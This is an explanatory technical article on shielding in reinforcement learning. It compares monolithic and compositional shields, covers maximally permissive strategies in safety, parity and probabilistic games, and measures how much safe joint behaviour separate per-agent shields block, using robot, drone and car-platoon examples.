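# How much safe behaviour compositional shields block, and what it costs a learning agent

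## Shields and the safe behaviour they block

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some of the actions it tries end badly, which matters much more for a drone or a car than in a board game. A shield is a runtime component that stops the agent from taking unsafe actions, both while it learns and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that a system meets a written specification.

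A shield can also block safe actions. Any shield does this to some extent, but how much also depends on whether engineers compute one shield for the whole system or several smaller shields for its parts. The smaller shields take far less computation, but together they may forbid behaviour that the single shield would have allowed.

An alternative to a shield is to penalize the agent for accidents and let it learn to avoid them. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* with pairs of agents that had to cross small grid maps without colliding. They raised the collision penalty from run to run. When the two agents learned independently, none of the penalties guaranteed an evaluation free of collisions. Higher penalties also made the agents slower to reach their targets, and on two of the four maps the agents learned to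 give up on reaching them. A more elaborate learning algorithm did better but still did not guarantee an evaluation free of collisions.

### From a model to a safety game

The usual mathematical description of an agent's world is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward for each transition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. The return is the total reward along a run, with later rewards counting for less:

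R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells. Its actions are to move north, east, south or west. Because of the wind, a move north may take it north with probability p and north-east with probability 1 − p.

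An engineer can build a shield from much less than the full MDP. The drone's destination and the air temperature affect how well the drone does its job but not whether it hits a building, so the engineer can leave them out. The result is an abstract model, which may have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many. Alshiekh and colleagues require this model to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real environment can do.

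The other ingredient is a safety specification, a formal statement that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the valve opens or closes, it must keep that setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Because the valve rule refers to the past, they translate the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. This one tracks how recently the valve moved and enters an error state when a run breaks a rule.

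Pairing each state of the automaton with each state of the abstract model gives the states of a safety game, 602 of them for the water tank. The game has two players: the controller picks the actions, and the environment picks whatever the model leaves open, such as the exact inflow or the direction of a gust. The controller wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. The game leaves out the model's probabilities, a step that *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes as replacing probabilities with possibilities. Any transition with a probability above zero stays in the game.

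The winning region W is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, an algorithm works backwards from the accidents:

- D₀ is the set of unsafe states.
- Dₖ₊₁ is Dₖ together with every state in which each available action leaves the environment some move into Dₖ.

The sets grow until they stop changing, and W is everything outside the final set. In Könighofer and colleagues' drone example, the drone can go north or east from a cell next to a building. Either way the wind can carry it into the building, so the cell is dangerous although no crash has happened there. Cells from which the environment can force the drone into any cell already found dangerous are dangerous too.

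The shield then follows directly from W. In a state s of the winning region it allows

allowed(s) = {a : every state that can follow s after action a lies in W}.

By the definition of W, this set is never empty, so the agent always has an allowed action. In the water tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Because of the three-second rule, a tank at 94 litres could take in 2 litres a second for three seconds, lose nothing and reach 100. The shield therefore acts some time before any rule is broken. It is also maximally permissive, meaning that no other correct shield for the same game allows more, because merging two correct shields yields another correct one.

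### Masking and replacing

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In masking, also known as pre-shielding, the shield limits the agent's choices to safe actions. In replacement, the agent proposes an action and the shield substitutes a safe one if the proposal is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues note that masking is simple if the learning algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions and can be awkward otherwise, whereas replacement works with nearly any algorithm. Current software automates much of masking. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model from a grid-world environment, computes the shield and gives the agent a list of the allowed actions at every step.

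If a shield replaces unsafe actions instead of masking them, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about an action it proposed but did not carry out. Alshiekh and colleagues give two options. The agent can record a negative reward for the proposed action, and so learn that it is unsafe without having an accident. Or it can credit the proposed action with the reward the substitute earned, in which case it never learns to avoid the unsafe action. Under both schemes the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action the shield selected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the same rule for the critic, which estimates how good an action is.

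With several agents, a shield that replaces unsafe actions also has to select whose action to change. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield picks a safe combination of actions that changes as few agents' choices as possible, and punishes only those agents. If one robot stays put and another tries to drive into it, the shield makes the second robot stay put too and punishes only that robot.

Whether a shield masks actions or replaces them hardly matters for how much it blocks. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert one form into the other. The choices that a replacing shield leaves unchanged form a mask, and adding a rule for picking substitutes turns a mask into a replacing shield. Both forms define, for each state, the set of actions the agent may take without risking a violation.

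### One shield or several

A monolithic shield, which many papers call centralised, is a single shield computed from the whole model and the whole specification. When a system has several agents, the model is a Markov game, in which the next state depends on what all the agents do. The monolithic shield then allows or blocks joint actions, each consisting of one action per agent taken at the same step.

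The algorithm for computing the winning region takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game is enormous. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of states, and each additional agent also multiplies the number of joint actions. Two robots with five moves each have 25 joint actions, four have 625, and ten have almost ten million. A grid of 100 cells has ten billion ways to place five robots. Könighofer and colleagues put the limit of the best current methods at billions of states, which small teams on small maps already reach.

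ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a monolithic shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Brorholt and colleagues studied a platoon of cars in which every car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car ahead. A shield for one car needs three variables: its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap. A monolithic shield for two controlled cars behind a third needs five. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing that shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% done. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 metres, the monolithic shield took 78 minutes to compute, and separate shields for the same property took 3 seconds.

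A compositional shield is a set of such shields, computed separately and applied together. The component shields can divide the work in different ways.

- A decentralised shield has one component per agent and no communication at run time. The shields for the car platoon are of this kind.
- A state-factored shield has components that each guard one region of the state space. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues gave each component a block of nine cells. An agent that wants to cross a border asks to leave one component and join the next, and if the next refuses, the agent stays where it is.
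- Components can also each enforce one property, for instance one for the water level in the tank and another for the valve timing.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example of separate shields blocking safe behaviour. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. They could be two robots on either side of a narrow doorway, where 1 means going through and 0 means waiting. The monolithic shield allows (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). If each agent instead has its own mask, which admits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does, only (0,0) remains, and both robots wait for as long as the situation lasts. In the paper's example, the team earns most when the first robot goes through, so the separate masks block the best safe joint action as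 well as the unsafe one.

### Why a shield blocks safe actions

Splitting is only one reason a shield may forbid harmless behaviour, and it is easy to blame splitting for losses it did not cause.

A coarse model is enough to cause over-restriction in a monolithic shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, and the proof makes clear what the claim covers. For every action that the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits the abstract model and in which that action could lead to a violation. Nothing requires this to be the real environment. Suppose the tank's inlet in fact never delivers more than 1.5 litres a second. Opening the valve at 94 litres is then perfectly safe, and the shield forbids it all the same. An over-strict specification has a similar effect. The platoon shield with a maximum gap of 50 metres must keep the cars out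 of every situation between 50 and 200 metres, all of which the original requirement allowed. (Models can also err in the other direction. As Könighofer and colleagues stress, a shield offers no protection against a danger that its model leaves out.)

Even with an exact model, a shield that assumes the worst case blocks behaviour that is safe enough. The safety game treats a gust with a probability of one in a million like a gust that is certain to come. Heck and colleagues observe that a classical shield may therefore block most actions, even though it is maximally permissive. Maximally permissive means only that no other zero-risk shield allows more. Könighofer and colleagues tested shields with different risk tolerances in a grid world where, in each cell, the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps sent the drone the long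 way round a building. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% let it fly between the buildings, and the agent learned faster and earned more reward. This is one small demonstration, but all the shields came from the same model, so the difference is due to the tolerance for risk.

Synthesising a separate shield for each robot blocks additional safe behaviour. The synthesis treats the other robot as part of the environment, so each shield has to guard against the worst that robot could do, as it does with the wind. A monolithic shield also has to guard against the wind, which nobody controls. But it controls both robots, so it can let one go by holding the other back.

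The permissiveness loss from splitting a shield is the difference, on a stated measure, between the compositional and the monolithic shield for the same model, specification and treatment of the environment. If the measure is the number of joint actions allowed, the loss in the two-robot example is 3 − 1 = 2. Comparing a compositional shield with no shield does not isolate this loss, because the result also includes the effect of shielding itself. In one test with four agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that an unshielded learner earned more reward than the same learner under a state-factored shield, but the unshielded learner caused about 14,400 collisions in 20,000 training episodes and the shielded one caused none. Part of the extra reward presumably came from unsafe behaviour that any shield would have blocked. Another part may be due to the splitting, but their monolithic method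 could not handle four agents, so there is no baseline for working out how much.

This difficulty is general, because compositional shields are most useful where a monolithic shield can't be computed. One way around it is to shrink the problem until both shields can be computed, as Brorholt and colleagues did with the 50-metre gap, but this makes the specification stricter for both. For the original limit of 200 metres, they computed a shield for a single car in 6.5 seconds and reused it along a platoon of ten. A monolithic shield would have required the tighter limit and a much shorter platoon, and might have blocked more safe driving than the separate shields do.

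## Maximally permissive strategies and when they exist

Comparing a compositional shield with the monolithic one makes sense because a safety game has one correct shield that allows everything any other correct shield allows. Many other requirements have no such shield. For example, if a robot must eventually deliver its parcel, or may crash in at most one run in ten, there can be several correct shields, each allowing something the others forbid.

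### Comparing strategies by what they allow

An ordinary strategy returns a single move in each situation, while a multi-strategy returns a non-empty set of allowed moves. A shield is a multi-strategy for the controller, and the learning agent chooses among the moves it allows. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011), Bouyer, Markey and colleagues give two practical reasons for allowing more than one move. If a move is temporarily unavailable, the controller needs another. Engineers can also combine multi-strategies for different requirements by keeping only the moves that all of them allow. This fails if no move remains, so Brorholt and colleagues combine two strategies only if they share at least one action in every state.

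To say that one multi-strategy allows more than another, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, compare the plays they permit. A play is a path through the game, finite or infinite. For a multi-strategy σ and a starting position v, let Beh(v, σ) be the set of plays that start in v and use only moves that σ allows. If σ does not guarantee a win from v, this set counts as empty, so a strategy gains nothing by allowing moves that lose. Then σ is at least as permissive as σ′ if

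Beh(v, σ′) ⊆ Beh(v, σ) for every position v.

If two multi-strategies each permit a play that the other forbids, neither is more permissive. A winning multi-strategy is maximally permissive if it permits every play that any winning multi-strategy permits. This is a stronger condition than being impossible to extend without losing, because several multi-strategies may be impossible to extend while none of them permits everything the others do.

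### Why safety games have a largest strategy

The water tank's shield is maximally permissive because merging two correct shields for a safety game yields another correct one. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be winning multi-strategies, and let W be the winning region. If σ₁ allows action a in state s after some play it permits, every state that can follow lies in W, because σ₁ still guarantees safety from there. The same holds for σ₂. Play therefore never leaves W under a third strategy that allows, in each state, whatever σ₁ or σ₂ allows there. W contains no unsafe state, so this strategy wins. The same argument applies to any number of strategies, so the union of all winning multi-strategies is also winning, and it permits everything that each of them permits.

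This union equals allowed(s), the rule that derives a shield from W. Any action the rule allows belongs to some winning strategy, one that takes the action and then plays safely from whatever state results. The largest strategy also needs no memory, because whether an action keeps the system in W depends only on the current state.

A small example shows the computation. A robot moves along a row of five cells, and cell 5 is a pit. Cell 4 slopes into the pit. Cell 3 is icy, so a robot that tries to go back from it may slide forward instead.

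| Cell | Action | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 |
| 1 | forward | 2 |
| 2 | back | 1 |
| 2 | forward | 3 |
| 3 | back | 2 or 4 |
| 3 | forward | 4 |
| 4 | any | 5 |

Working backwards from the pit, the method of Bernet and colleagues removes cells from the safe set {1, 2, 3, 4} until nothing changes.

- Round 1 removes cell 4, because every action there leads to the pit.
- Round 2 removes cell 3, because both of its actions can lead to cell 4.
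- Round 3 removes nothing, because the robot can go back from cell 2 to cell 1.

So W = {1, 2}. The largest strategy allows both actions in cell 1 and only "back" in cell 2. One winning strategy stays in cell 1 forever, and another alternates between cells 1 and 2. Their union is the largest strategy, and it allows plays that neither does, such as staying three times and then visiting cell 2.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) describes the result as a list of forbidden moves, which are the moves that leave the winning region. For the robot, the only forbidden move is going forward from cell 2.

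### Goals that the controller can postpone

The union argument fails when the controller has to eventually reach a goal. Suppose a robot in front of a door can wait or go through, and must eventually go through. The strategy "wait n times, then go" wins for every n ≥ 0. A multi-strategy that permits all of these plays has to allow waiting after any number of waits, so it also permits waiting forever, which loses.

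In this game, no winning multi-strategy permits everything the others do, and every one can be extended. Each must limit the number of waits, and raising that limit by one gives a more permissive strategy that still wins. A strategy that cannot depend on the past must go at once to win, because if it allows waiting once, it allows waiting every time.

Bernet and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Suppose an infinite path stays inside the winning region and still loses. For any finite number of steps, some winning strategy follows the path that far and then switches to a plan that wins. A maximally permissive strategy would have to permit all of these finite stretches. But a multi-strategy can forbid an infinite play only by forbidding a move at some finite point, so a strategy that permits every stretch also permits the whole losing path. A maximally permissive winning strategy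 can therefore exist only if every play that stays in the winning region wins, which makes the game effectively a safety game. Safety games avoid the problem because an unsafe play breaks the rule at a specific step.

Some games with a goal pass this test, for example if every path through the winning region leads to the goal. *A Turn-Based Approach for Qualitative Time Concurrent Games* gives a linear-time method for safety and reachability games that finds a most permissive strategy when there is one.

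### Permissive strategies in parity games

Requirements such as "deliver parcels again and again" can be expressed as parity games, a broad class of games in which every position has a number. The controller wins an infinite play if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Bernet and colleagues give an example with three positions, where the controller chooses every move. The left and right positions have the number 2, and the bottom position has the number 1. From the left, the controller can move to the right or the bottom. From the bottom, it can move only to the right. From the right, it can move to the left or stay where it is. It loses if it visits the bottom position infinitely often.

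Among strategies without memory, two cannot be extended. One allows every move except left to bottom, and the other allows every move except right to left. Allowing every move would permit the loop from left to bottom to right and back to left, which loses. A strategy with memory can permit more by allowing the bottom position a fixed number of times before blocking it. As with the robot at the door, that number can always be increased.

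Since there is no maximum, Bernet and colleagues choose a more modest target. They call a strategy permissive if it permits every play that any memoryless winning strategy permits, and they prove that every parity game has such a strategy with finite memory. Their construction turns the parity game into a safety game by adding counters:

1. For each odd number p, the strategy counts visits to positions carrying p. A visit to a smaller number resets the count.
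2. The limit for p is the number of positions that carry it. A full counter carries over to the next smaller odd number, as digits do in an odometer.
3. The controller must prevent the leading counter from overflowing.

Keeping the counters from overflowing is a safety requirement, so there is a largest strategy for it. This strategy permits all plays of memoryless winning strategies, because those plays never overflow the counters. If a play of a memoryless strategy exceeded the limit for an odd number p with no smaller number in between, it would visit some position twice. The play could then repeat that loop forever, with p as the smallest number, and the strategy would lose. In the three-position example, the limit for the number 1 is one visit, after which the largest strategy blocks the move into the bottom position.

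The safety game can be exponentially larger than the original game, but Bernet and colleagues avoid building it in full. Their algorithm takes no longer than the best method known at the time for just finding the winning positions.

Using memoryless strategies as the standard is partly a convenience. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) extends the construction to Muller games, in which the exact set of positions visited infinitely often decides the winner. Memoryless strategies do not suffice to win these games, so the paper instead requires a permissive strategy to cover all strategies that keep the opponent's score, a count similar to the counters above, below a fixed limit. Bouyer and colleagues replace the inclusion of plays with a numerical penalty for every blocked move. This makes any two multi-strategies comparable, and they prove that a most permissive one exists under this measure.

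### Shields that enforce progress

A shield for a goal has to act at run time even though no largest strategy exists. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, build such shields for all ω-regular specifications, the class that parity games capture. They start from a strategy template, a compact description of many winning strategies at once. The template puts three kinds of conditions on a run:

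- The agent never takes an unsafe action.
- It takes each co-live action only finitely often.
- If it keeps returning to states where a live group of actions is available, it also keeps taking actions from that group.

For the robot at the door, "go" forms a live group. The template allows the robot to wait any finite number of times but not forever. No multi-strategy can do this, because the template's condition applies to the infinite run as a whole.

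A shield has only a finite part of the infinite run available at any time, so it needs a rule for each step. Anand and colleagues' shield adjusts the action probabilities in the agent's policy. An unsafe action gets probability zero. A co-live action loses some probability for each time the agent has taken it. An action in a live group gains γ times the number of visits since the agent last took an action from that group, where γ is the enforcement parameter. The shield then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

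Suppose the policy at the door waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. After n waits, the shield lowers the probability of waiting to 0.9/(1 + γn). With γ = 1 and θ = 0.05, this probability reaches the threshold θ after 17 waits, and the robot then has to go. With γ = 0.1, it can wait up to 170 times. Every setting gives one of the strategies that limit the number of waits, and a lower γ always gives a more permissive one.

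Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the specification from every state of the winning region. They also prove that the shield's interference can be made arbitrarily small. For every tolerance ε and history length, there are settings of γ and θ under which each history of that length that can still lead to success is at most ε less likely than under the original policy. A smaller ε needs different settings, so no single shield interferes least.

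In experiments on 383 random grid worlds, a higher γ made the robot visit a required region more often but moved its average reward further from the optimum. The reward moved away from the optimum faster when the region was far from the reward. The method scaled to a kitchen game with 2.2 million states, which took about an hour to compute. Anand and colleagues also tested a simulated lunar lander whose policy had learned to land safely but not on the helipad. Over 200 runs, the lander reached the helipad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with a pure safety shield, and 87% with a progress shield and a suitable γ. The proofs do not apply to this result because the lander's shield came from a crude grid model that ignored most of the physics.

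### Allowing a small risk

Probability bounds lack a largest shield, even though they concern safety and any accident happens at a definite step. Suppose a task has two steps, and at each the agent can take a careful route with no risk or a shortcut with an accident probability of 0.1. The overall probability of an accident must not exceed 0.1.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|
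| careful | careful | 0 |
| shortcut | careful | 0.1 |
| careful | shortcut | 0.1 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |

Either shortcut is acceptable, but taking both is not. A memoryless shield has to allow the shortcut at step 1 only or at step 2 only, and neither option permits everything the other does. If the agent does not randomise, a shield with memory can allow the second shortcut exactly when the agent was careful at step 1, permitting all three acceptable plans. A shield based only on the risk each action adds, as in some earlier designs, may allow both shortcuts and break the bound.

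Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, which may be a random mixture of actions, and returns the choice to carry out. The shield allows a policy if it never changes that policy's choices. Heck and colleagues ask for two guarantees: every policy becomes safe under the shield, and the shield allows every policy that was already safe. A classical zero-risk shield provides both when the risk bound is zero. For any bound strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that there is a five-state model in which no shield provides both, even though a shield can use the whole history.

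In the proof, a coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room, and each room offers a safe action and an unsafe one that always causes an accident. The bound on the risk of an accident is 0.5. A policy that takes the unsafe action only in the left room has a risk of exactly 0.5, so a fully permissive shield must allow it, and the same is true of a policy that takes it only in the right room. But a shield that allows the unsafe action in both rooms also allows a policy that takes it in both, which has a risk of 1. Each run passes through only one room, so even a complete history does not show what the policy would have done in the other.

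An optimistic shield assumes the policy acts as safely as possible on the paths not taken. It allows every safe policy, but in the fork it also allows the accident in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths. It is always safe, but it blocks the accident in both rooms, and in the experiments it was as strict as a classical shield. Heck and colleagues therefore aim for a saturated shield, a safe shield that cannot allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. Saturated shields always exist, and there are usually many. In the fork, for every p between 0 and 1, one saturated shield allows the accident with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right.

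One way to approach a saturated shield in practice is to start with the classical shield and go through a log of the agent's choices, allowing each one if the shield stays safe. The order matters because an early choice may use up allowed risk that a more useful later choice would need. An online version builds the shield during operation and updates it only between episodes, because a mid-episode update could let unsafe policies through.

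Heck and colleagues measure permissiveness as the share of an agent's choices that the shield allows during the first 50 steps. Their test problems include a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery maps and a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out. One agent is greedy and ignores safety, one is timid and prefers safe choices, and one acts at random. The table shows some of the results. The history-based shield learned from a million logged steps.

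| Problem and agent | Risk without shield | Bound | Classical | Memoryless | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.2% |
| Small drone map, greedy | 0.240 | 0.2 | 20.7% | 23.9% | 65.6% |
| Large drone map, greedy | 0.912 | 0.2 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 74.3% |
| Small drone map, timid | 0.014 | 0.05 | 55.4% | 55.4% | 85.5% |
| Small drone map, random | 0.962 | 0.2 | 72.2% | 81.2% | 72.2% |
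| Battery device, greedy | 0.479 | 0.2 | 77.1% | 92.4% | 90.8% |

On the large drone map, the memoryless shield allowed the greedy agent no more choices than the classical shield did, while the history-based shield allowed more than four times as many. Although the timid agent on the small map was already well within its bound, the history-based shield still blocked about one in seven of its choices. The memoryless shield did better than the history-based shield on the battery device and with the random drone. It applies a decision about a state to every history that reaches that state, so it needs less data. A random agent rarely repeats a long history, which probably explains why the history-based shield gained nothing with that agent. The comparison therefore reflects both the value of memory and the amount of data.

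### Choosing a reference

For pure safety, the loss relative to the maximum is well defined because the monolithic shield for a given model and specification is unique and allows everything that any correct compositional shield allows. This holds even when there are several best ways to split the shield, as in the doorway example, where separate masks could let one robot or the other through, but not both.

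For goals and probability bounds, someone has to choose the reference, and the choice changes the answer. For example, a shield for the fork that allows the accident only in the left room loses nothing compared with the saturated shield for p = 1. Compared with the saturated shield for p = 0, it blocks a safe policy and allows another that the reference blocks, so a simple difference does not describe the gap. A shield can always be measured by the share of an agent's own choices that it lets through, but that share depends on the agent. On the small drone map, the same classical shield let through 20.7% of the greedy agent's choices, 55.4% of the timid agent's and 72.2% of the random agent's.

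## How compositional synthesis removes safe joint actions

A compositional shield whose components divide only the specification need not block anything that a monolithic shield allows. It usually does block more if several agents also divide the decisions or the information.

### Splitting the specification

Suppose one controller observes the whole state, chooses every joint action and must satisfy two safety properties, φ₁ and φ₂. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the maximally permissive shields for φ₁ and φ₂ respectively, and let σ be the monolithic shield for both properties. The obvious way to combine σ₁ and σ₂ is to intersect them.

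This intersection allows at least as much as σ. Because σ enforces both properties, it is a correct shield for φ₁ alone and for φ₂ alone. Since σ₁ and σ₂ allow everything that any correct shield for their own property allows,

σ(s) ⊆ σ₁(s) ∩ σ₂(s) for every state s.

Intersecting the actions that separate shields allow can also allow too much. Suppose a drone must stay out of a no-fly zone and must never run out of battery. At the end of a canyon it can turn left, through the no-fly zone, or right, where no charger is within range. The no-fly shield allows the right turn and the battery shield allows the left turn, so both let the drone fly into the canyon. At the end, the two shields have no allowed action in common. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a dead end with a system of seven states.

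The remedy is to solve a second safety game, in which the controller may use only actions from the intersection and loses if it has none left. Solving it removes the dead end, then every action after which the environment can force the drone into the dead end, and so on backwards. The resulting shield is exactly σ, for two reasons:

- Every run it permits stays within σ₁ and σ₂ and never gets stuck, so the run satisfies both properties. The result therefore allows nothing that σ forbids.
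- σ uses only actions from the intersection and never gets stuck, so it wins the second game. The largest strategy for that game therefore allows everything that σ allows.

Corsi and colleagues use this result for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Covering every combination of k possible obstacles would take 2ᵏ shields, so they compute one shield per obstacle in advance. At each step, they intersect the shields for the obstacles in view and remove the dead ends. This was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time.

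The same idea appeared earlier in the synthesis of controllers from logical specifications. Filiot, Jin and Raskin, in *Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis*, call the largest strategy of a safety game its master plan, and they prove that the master plans of the parts are enough to compute the master plan of the whole. One of their algorithms solves the parts, combines the results, looks one step ahead for dead ends, and passes any newly forbidden moves back to the parts, repeating until nothing changes. On the largest of their scalable test formulas, checking whether a controller exists took 686 seconds with one monolithic method, 29 seconds with another and 4 seconds with a compositional method. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*, automatically split specifications written as logic circuits into parts.

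All this relies on every component being maximally permissive. *A Compositional Framework for Controller Synthesis* (Baier, Klein and Klüppelholz, 2011) builds on most general strategies, which generate every way of deciding that meets an objective. *Compositional Synthesis and Most General Controllers*, a thesis, explains that when controllers are added one after another, a first controller that is stricter than necessary may remove behaviour that a later objective needs. For example, a no-fly controller that always sends the drone into the canyon would satisfy its own property but leave the battery controller no other route, even if a route around the canyon satisfied both properties.

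Compositional synthesis can also divide the problem by parts of the system instead of by property. In *Scaling GR(1) synthesis via a compositional framework for LTL discrete event control*, Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel build maximally permissive safe controllers step by step for subsets of the system's parts. They simplify each controlled subset by hiding events that matter only inside it.

### Separate choices

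A single controller can allow every safe joint action, because it picks the joint action and sends each agent its part. Agents that can't communicate have to choose separately. If agent 1's mask allows the set A₁ and agent 2's mask allows the set A₂, any action in A₁ may occur with any action in A₂. The permitted joint actions therefore form the Cartesian product A₁ × A₂, also called a rectangle. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield Cartesian if its safe joint actions always form such a product.

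The monolithic shield for the two robots at the doorway is not Cartesian. It allows (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), where 1 means going through. Each robot uses both of its actions somewhere in this set, so separate masks that permit all three joint actions would also permit (1,1). Two rectangles of safe joint actions are as large as possible:

- {0,1} × {0} = {(0,0), (1,0)}, in which only robot 1 may go through.
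- {0} × {0,1} = {(0,0), (0,1)}, in which only robot 2 may go through.

Either choice blocks one of the three safe joint actions, and neither rectangle contains the other. The union argument for safety games fails here because merging the two solutions robot by robot gives both robots the mask {0,1}, which allows the collision. Two correct monolithic shields can always be merged into a correct one because the merge combines joint actions, whereas merging separate masks combines each robot's actions individually.

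Letting each robot choose independently at random does not solve this problem. If each has a positive probability of going through, there is a chance that both go through at the same step, which a zero-risk shield must rule out.

The loss may be small and occur in only a few states. Suppose two robots in an open grid stand on either side of one free cell, and each can move in four directions or stay. Of the 25 joint actions, only the one in which both enter the free cell is unsafe. To prevent it, separate masks must block one robot from entering the cell, which leaves 4 × 5 = 20 of the 24 safe joint actions. When the robots are a few cells apart, all 25 are safe and the masks block nothing.

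Letting agents choose their actions separately never shrinks the winning region by itself. A single safe joint action is a rectangle of size one, so in every state of the region the agents can at least follow a joint action fixed in advance for that state, provided they all know the state. Separate choice can only reduce the number of safe joint actions available in those states.

### Guarding against the other agents

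Many methods block more than separate choice requires, because they allow an agent only those actions that are safe against every teammate choice:

allowedᵢ(s) = {aᵢ : (aᵢ, b) is safe in s for every combination b of the other agents' actions}.

At the doorway this leaves only (0,0). In the open grid, both robots lose the contested cell, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 joint actions. They would be just as safe if one of them kept its full mask, which would leave 20, but under the rule neither can assume that the other will avoid the cell.

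The rule can also shrink the winning region. Suppose robot 1 could enter a dead-end alley to pick up a parcel. Under a monolithic shield it can go in at any time, because the shield keeps robot 2 from hitting it. A separate shield for robot 1 must guard against robot 2 following it in and hitting it at the far end, so it forbids the alley unless robot 2 is far enough away for robot 1 to get in and out first. Working backwards, it may also forbid positions from which robot 2 could chase robot 1 into the alley. Two cooperating robots would be safe in these states, but the separate shield excludes them from the winning region.

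Adalat and colleagues use a test environment where the task depends entirely on cooperation. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The specification requires that, until the runner reaches the goal, it can always get back through any door it has entered. A holder might step off its plate at any moment, so the runner's separate mask has to keep the runner out of the door areas. In this environment and two others, no shield can guarantee the chosen specification against arbitrary teammates. The runner can move only if its shield can rely on some promise from the holders.

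A single controller can also lose permitted behaviour if its specification leaves out an assumption about the environment. Filiot and colleagues shorten their sub-specifications by dropping any environment assumption that shares no signals with the requirement it supports. One of their examples requires a controller to keep granting access as long as requests keep arriving. Without the assumption, the controller has to keep granting access even if requests stop. A controller that issues one grant after each request satisfies the original specification but not the shortened one. Adding a rule that each grant must wait for a new request makes the shortened version impossible to satisfy. The simplification is safe because any controller for the shortened version also satisfies the original. In their experiments it removed every solution in only one case, but it can remove permitted behaviour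 even when a solution remains.

### More than two agents

With more agents, the cost of separate choice depends heavily on the safety rule. Suppose n agents each choose 0 or 1.

Under the rule "at most one agent may choose 1", n + 1 joint actions are safe: the one in which every agent chooses 0, and the n in which exactly one agent chooses 1. A safe rectangle can't allow two agents to choose 1, because it would then include a joint action in which both do. At most one agent can therefore have both actions available, so the largest safe rectangles contain two joint actions, however many agents there are. There are n of these rectangles, one for each agent.

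Requiring each agent's action to be safe whatever its teammates choose removes more safe joint actions. With two agents, each can still choose 0. With three or more, no action meets the requirement, even though the agents would be safe if they all chose 0, because an agent that chooses 0 cannot stop two others from choosing 1.

Melcer and colleagues mention a rule under which an even number of agents must pick a given action. If each of n agents has two actions, half of all joint actions satisfy the rule, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ are safe. But if one agent switches its action while the others keep theirs, a safe joint action becomes unsafe. Separate masks therefore cannot leave any agent a choice, and together they can permit only one joint action. With ten agents, that is one of 512 safe joint actions.

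A third rule, "not all agents may choose 1", is much milder. It describes a team that must always leave somebody on guard. Only one joint action is unsafe, and a rectangle must deny choice 1 to one agent to exclude it. The other agents keep both choices, so the largest rectangle has 2ⁿ⁻¹ joint actions, a little more than half of the safe ones. If each agent must guarantee safety whatever the others do, every agent has to choose 0 and stay on guard.

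| Rule | Agents | Safe joint actions | Largest rectangle | Safe against every teammate choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one may choose 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At most one may choose 1 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| An even number must choose 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| An even number must choose 1 | 10 | 512 | 1 | 0 |
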